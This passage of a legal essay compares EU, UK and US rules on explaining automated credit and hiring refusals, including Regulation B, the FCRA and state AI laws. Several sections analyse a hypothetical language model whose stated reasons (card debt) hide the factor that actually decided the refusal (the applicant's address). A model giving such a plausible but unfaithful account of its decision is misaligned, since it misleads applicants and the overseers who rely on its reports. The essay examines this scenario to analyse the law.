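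British judges may take CJEU rulings made after 2020 into account, but aren't bound by them. They could follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling or decide that a general description of the system is enough. The 2025 act also limits a request for personal data to what the company can find with a reasonable and proportionate search. A lender might argue that rerunning its model for each refused applicant goes beyond a search because it creates new information.

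A 2021 Spanish decree requires companies to tell works councils, which represent employees, about the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. A rejected applicant has no seat on the works council, so she benefits only if its members use what they learn to challenge a bad system.

### Whether a fluent but false explanation is enough

A language model can easily write an explanation that is concise and intelligible, as the CJEU requires. But if the lender's model refused the van driver because of her address and the letter cites only her card debt, the lender has not explained the procedure "actually applied", however convincing the letter is. In the terms used for AI explanations, the court requires an explanation to be faithful as well as plausible.

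A lender that honestly believed the letter could avoid a fine, but it would still owe the applicant a true explanation. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and a lender that forwards its model's stated reasons without testing them has little evidence of that. Records of rerunning the model with changes to her debt, job history and address would be much better evidence.

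The law is less clear about a letter that is true but incomplete. The CJEU requires an explanation to include all the relevant information and also to be short. If forty small influences led to the refusal, a lender can't fully meet both requirements, and the court gave no rule for choosing what to leave out. Leaving out an address that decided the outcome would be hard to defend, because the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used. A lender that has never tested how addresses affect its decisions may not know that it has left anything out.

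Article 86 may be easier to satisfy with a false explanation. Suppose an underwriter reads the model's paragraph about card debt, agrees with it and signs the refusal. The lender could argue that card debt was a main element of the decision because it was the underwriter's reason, even though the model proposed the refusal because of the address. The lender would still have to describe the model's part truthfully. A court might well read the GDPR's words "actually applied" into Article 86, but until one does, the lender can present a justification as an explanation.

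The bigger difficulty is that someone has to notice when an explanation is wrong. CK had good reason to be suspicious, because the phone company had refused her a €10 contract for bad credit, while the score she got from Dun & Bradstreet showed very good credit. The van driver's letter contains no such contradiction. The Vienna court had asked whether information is meaningful only if the applicant can check it, and the CJEU didn't require that. It told companies to explain what they actually did, but gave applicants no general right to the means of checking the explanation.

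A data protection authority has more power, since it can demand all the information it needs from a lender. The van driver would first have to give it a reason to investigate, but it could then examine the results of running her application with a different address, which would probably settle the matter in an afternoon.

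## What American law gives a rejected applicant

In 1976, long before lenders used neural networks, Congress gave Americans the right to know why they were refused a loan. It did so by amending the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. Legislators thought that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and that rejected applicants could use the reasons to improve their finances or correct a mistake.

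The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes and interprets. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the van driver's lender to tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving her completed application. If the lender refuses her, it must send an adverse action notice with either the reasons or a statement that she can ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has another 30 to answer, so she could wait about four months to find out why.

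The reasons must be specific. The lender can't just write that she fell short of its minimum score or didn't meet its internal standards.

### The factors a lender actually used

The CFPB's official interpretation of the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This comes close to legally requiring faithfulness and resembles the European court's later phrase "actually applied".

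A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose its actual reasons even when they make little sense to the applicant. The interpretation gives the age of the applicant's car as an example. If the model marked the van driver down for writing her employer's name in capital letters, the lender would have to say so in the notice, even though "too much debt" would sound more sensible.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, though. The interpretation allows the lender to write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice that listed only "income" could therefore be accurate and lawful without telling her how much more she would need to earn. The regulation doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

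The interpretation also covers decisions made by a model and a person together. The reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If the model refuses the van driver because of her address and an underwriter only signs the refusal, the notice should give the model's reason, even if the underwriter thought the problem was card debt. If the model's score is borderline and the underwriter makes the final decision, the notice must include reasons from both. The EU's AI Act is less clear about whether a lender could give the underwriter's reason alone.

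The interpretation has one set of rules for scoring systems and another for people who use their judgement. A language model that reads an application and returns "refuse" resembles both, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. The general requirement of accuracy applies in both cases.

If the lender used a credit score to refuse her, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to tell her the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries about her credit. These factors explain the score, which may come from another company, but not the lender's decision. The CFPB says they can't replace the reasons required by Regulation B.

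### Picking reasons from a scorecard

A lender that uses a scorecard can work out the principal reasons for a rejection by subtraction. It can compare the applicant's points for each item with the average for all applicants, or for only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The items on which the applicant fell furthest below the average are the principal reasons. The CFPB accepts either comparison, and any other method that gives substantially similar results.

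In this invented example, the pass mark is 90 and the applicant has 65 points:

| Item | Her points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 45 | 25 | 28 | 8 |
| Card use | 30 | 40 | 10 | 43 | 13 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 22 | 7 | 20 | 5 |

Her main problem is payment history if the lender compares her with all applicants, but card use if it compares her with those who just passed, because many of them also paid late but made up for it by using little of their credit limits. The lender may use either comparison. If there were only three items, it could list them all and she would lose little. If there were twenty items and the lender gave four reasons, its choice of comparison could decide which reasons she sees. Neither comparison shows which item she could improve soonest.

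A neural network makes this step harder because it doesn't give points for each item. The lender can calculate Shapley values instead. For a scorecard, these equal the shortfalls from the average of all applicants, but for a network they can conflict with the results of other methods. It is also hard to tell whether a method's results are "substantially similar" to those of the two accepted methods, since both start from points that the network doesn't assign.

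With a language model, even the list of possible reasons is unclear. An applicant might write, "I moved here in March to be near my new job." If that sentence lowers her chances, the reason could be her address, her short time in the job or the way she writes.

### What the CFPB withdrew

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for rejecting an applicant. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it didn't understand its own model. A footnote added that explanations computed after the fact only approximate a model, and that a lender relying on them must be able to check their accuracy, which might be impossible with some models.

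A second circular, from 2023, concerned the sample forms that many lenders use for their notices. These forms have boxes for common reasons, such as length of employment and excessive obligations in relation to income, which match the reasons the language model gave for refusing the van driver. A lender could tick both boxes without anyone noticing a problem, even if her address had decided the outcome.

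The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The agency also said it didn't intend to prioritize enforcing such guidance while the withdrawal lasted.

NCLC (2025), an American consumer law centre, points out that the withdrawal left the underlying statutes, regulations and official interpretations unchanged. The circulars mostly applied these older rules to new technology. Under the instructions for the sample forms, for example, a lender already couldn't just tick the nearest box when the real reason wasn't on the form. Regulation B has no exception for models that a lender can't understand, so I think the 2022 circular's main conclusion is still right. But a lender now has less reason to fear that the CFPB will enforce it, and an applicant may have to bring her own lawsuit.

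A 2026 change to Regulation B may matter more to the van driver. Before it took effect, she could argue that a lender's use of addresses was unlawful because it disproportionately harmed one racial group without sufficient justification, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new rule expressly removed this "effects test" from 21 July 2026. The rule's other main changes concern special lending programmes and discouraging people from applying, not the duty to give reasons. The notice should therefore still tell her that her address counted against her, but Regulation B gives her fewer ways to challenge the lender's use of it.

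### Rejected job applicants

If an employer rejected the van driver for a delivery job, no general federal law would entitle her to reasons. Federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age or disability, but an employer usually doesn't have to give its reasons until someone has produced evidence of discrimination.

The FCRA helps when an employer uses a report from an outside company, such as a criminal record check. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. Afterwards it must tell her which company supplied the report and that she can dispute mistakes in it. This helps someone whose report contains another person's conviction. But the FCRA doesn't require the employer to explain how it weighed the report or why it preferred someone else.

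Whether a score from hiring software counts as such a report is disputed. The act covers information that an outside company gathers or evaluates about a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics for use in hiring. A rating based on information that a company has collected about candidates from several places may well fit this description, but the output of software that only sorts the résumés an employer has received fits it less well.

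In 2024 the CFPB took the broad view in a circular on background dossiers and algorithmic scores for hiring, but it withdrew the circular on the same day as the others. In January 2026 two job applicants sued the hiring software company Eightfold, arguing that its candidate scores are consumer reports under the act, which Eightfold disputes. If courts accept the argument, candidates could see a report and challenge its data before a rejection became final. They would still have no right to an explanation of how the software turned the data into a score.

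A rejected applicant can sue for discrimination without being told why they were rejected. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, so he suspected that no person had read his application. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. The company denies the claim.

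In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the main claims proceed, on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software. In May 2025 she allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

Mobley had to infer what had happened from the number and speed of the rejections. A letter from each employer might not have helped him much, because a hundred letters saying that other candidates had more relevant experience would all look reasonable. The letters would have been more useful if their reasons had been accurate enough to reveal a common factor, such as a personality test or the year he graduated. To support his claim, he needs data on how the software treated older and younger applicants, which he can get from Workday only through the court.

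### What state and city laws add

Some states and cities have begun to fill this gap, mostly by making companies disclose that they use software. The table compares what an applicant learns under six laws. The Colorado and California rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Before the decision | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B (credit) | Nothing about the model | The principal reasons, or an offer to provide them |
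| FCRA (jobs, when an outside report counts against her) | A copy of the report | Who supplied it, and how to dispute errors |
| Colorado (credit and jobs, among others) | That the company uses software | A description of the decision and the software's role, with her rights to correct data and seek human review |
| California (credit and jobs, among others) | What information affects the output, how the business uses it, and her rights | On request, how the system processed her information and what it produced |
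| Illinois (jobs) | That the employer uses AI | Nothing more |
| New York City (jobs) | That the employer uses a tool, and which qualifications and characteristics it assesses | Nothing more |

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It never took effect. The state replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower act, SB 26-189, as described in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

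The new act covers software that "materially influences" an important decision about a person, even if the software doesn't make the decision on its own. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), which compares the Colorado and California rules, takes this to mean that the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

After a rejection, the company has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. This description might not explain the reasons for the rejection. An employer could truthfully say that the software ranked the candidates and that the recruiter relied heavily on the ranking, without saying what lowered the applicant's rank. The draft rules that Byte Back describes did propose detailed standards for these disclosures, so the disclosures' value will depend on how strictly the state applies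 the final version.

The applicant can also correct inaccurate personal data, such as a wrong job history, but not opinions, predictions or scores, such as a low rating for reliability. She can still ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

Colorado adopted its detailed rules on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that companies must provide human review only where it is commercially reasonable, which depends on factors such as the harm to the applicant, the cost and the availability of qualified staff. An employer that rejected 170 people and needed 15 minutes to review each case would need about 42 hours of staff time if all of them asked for a review. It could refuse because of the cost, but it would have to give specific evidence for doing so.

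Lenders can use their federal notices to meet Colorado's disclosure requirement if those notices also satisfy the state law. A van driver refused a loan in Denver would have a federal right to the principal reasons, and state rights to correct her data and ask for a review. A rejected job applicant there would have the same state rights but no federal right to the reasons.

According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the act also excludes tools used only for administrative work, such as summarising or organising information for a person to review. But if a language model condenses a ten-page application to five lines and leaves out the candidate's most relevant experience, a recruiter may reject her without knowing she had it. A court might decide that such a tool does more than administrative work, but the candidate would first have to find out that the summary left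 out her experience.

### California's test for human involvement

California's rules on automated decisions can give an applicant more information than Colorado's, but they cover fewer decisions. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, such as those with yearly revenue above roughly $28 million. Colorado's act has no size limit and also covers non-profit organisations.

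The rules also apply only when software substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

Suppose software ranks 200 candidates for ten interviews, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 30 applications. For the 170 she never reads, the software has probably replaced a human decision, so those candidates could ask a large Californian employer what the system produced and how it used their information. The 20 she reads and rejects probably couldn't, even if the ranking influenced her. Colorado's test might cover both groups, provided the ranking affected the outcome.

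A business covered by California's rules must tell people in advance which kinds of personal information affect the tool's output, how it will use the output and what happens if they opt out. It must generally let them either opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. Employers don't have to offer either option for a tool they use only to assess whether candidates can do the job, as long as it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A candidate who thinks the tool doesn't meet these conditions will struggle to prove it from her own result.

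The right to information requires a business to explain how the system processed the particular person's information to generate the output, what the output was and how it was used. If the system is a language model, the employer can easily disclose that the candidate scored 41 out of 100, but explaining how the model produced that score is much harder.

### Notices that say little, and an audit law with few audits

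Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. It also prohibits them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. This is the clearest ban in any of these laws on the kind of influence the van driver suspects, but it covers employment, not loans. The notice also doesn't have to include whether a ZIP code affected a particular decision, so a rejected candidate would have little to base a complaint on.

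New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. The law doesn't require the employer to tell a candidate why it rejected her.

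Few employers seem to have published anything. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The rest may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law.

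The city has done little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Relying on complaints works badly when candidates don't know that software rejected them.

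### Whether the state laws will last

Colorado's act may take effect before anyone can enforce it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has challenged the act in federal court. The law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the company has 28 days after the rules are adopted, or until about 17 December 2026, to ask the court to block the act. A court order bars the state's attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

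In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) also asked the state, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to give businesses at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The state had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw objected that this promise wasn't binding and didn't define those words.

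Applicants, by contrast, have reason to worry that the policy could give low priority to a very common way of misleading them. A company that passes on a model's false explanation in good faith isn't breaking the law intentionally, and the violation may not seem egregious unless it affects many people.

The federal government has also tried to restrict state laws on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so these laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

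A federal law that overrode only state AI laws would leave Regulation B in place, so the van driver could still demand the principal reasons she was refused. Job applicants would lose more, because in most cases they have no federal right to be told why they were rejected.
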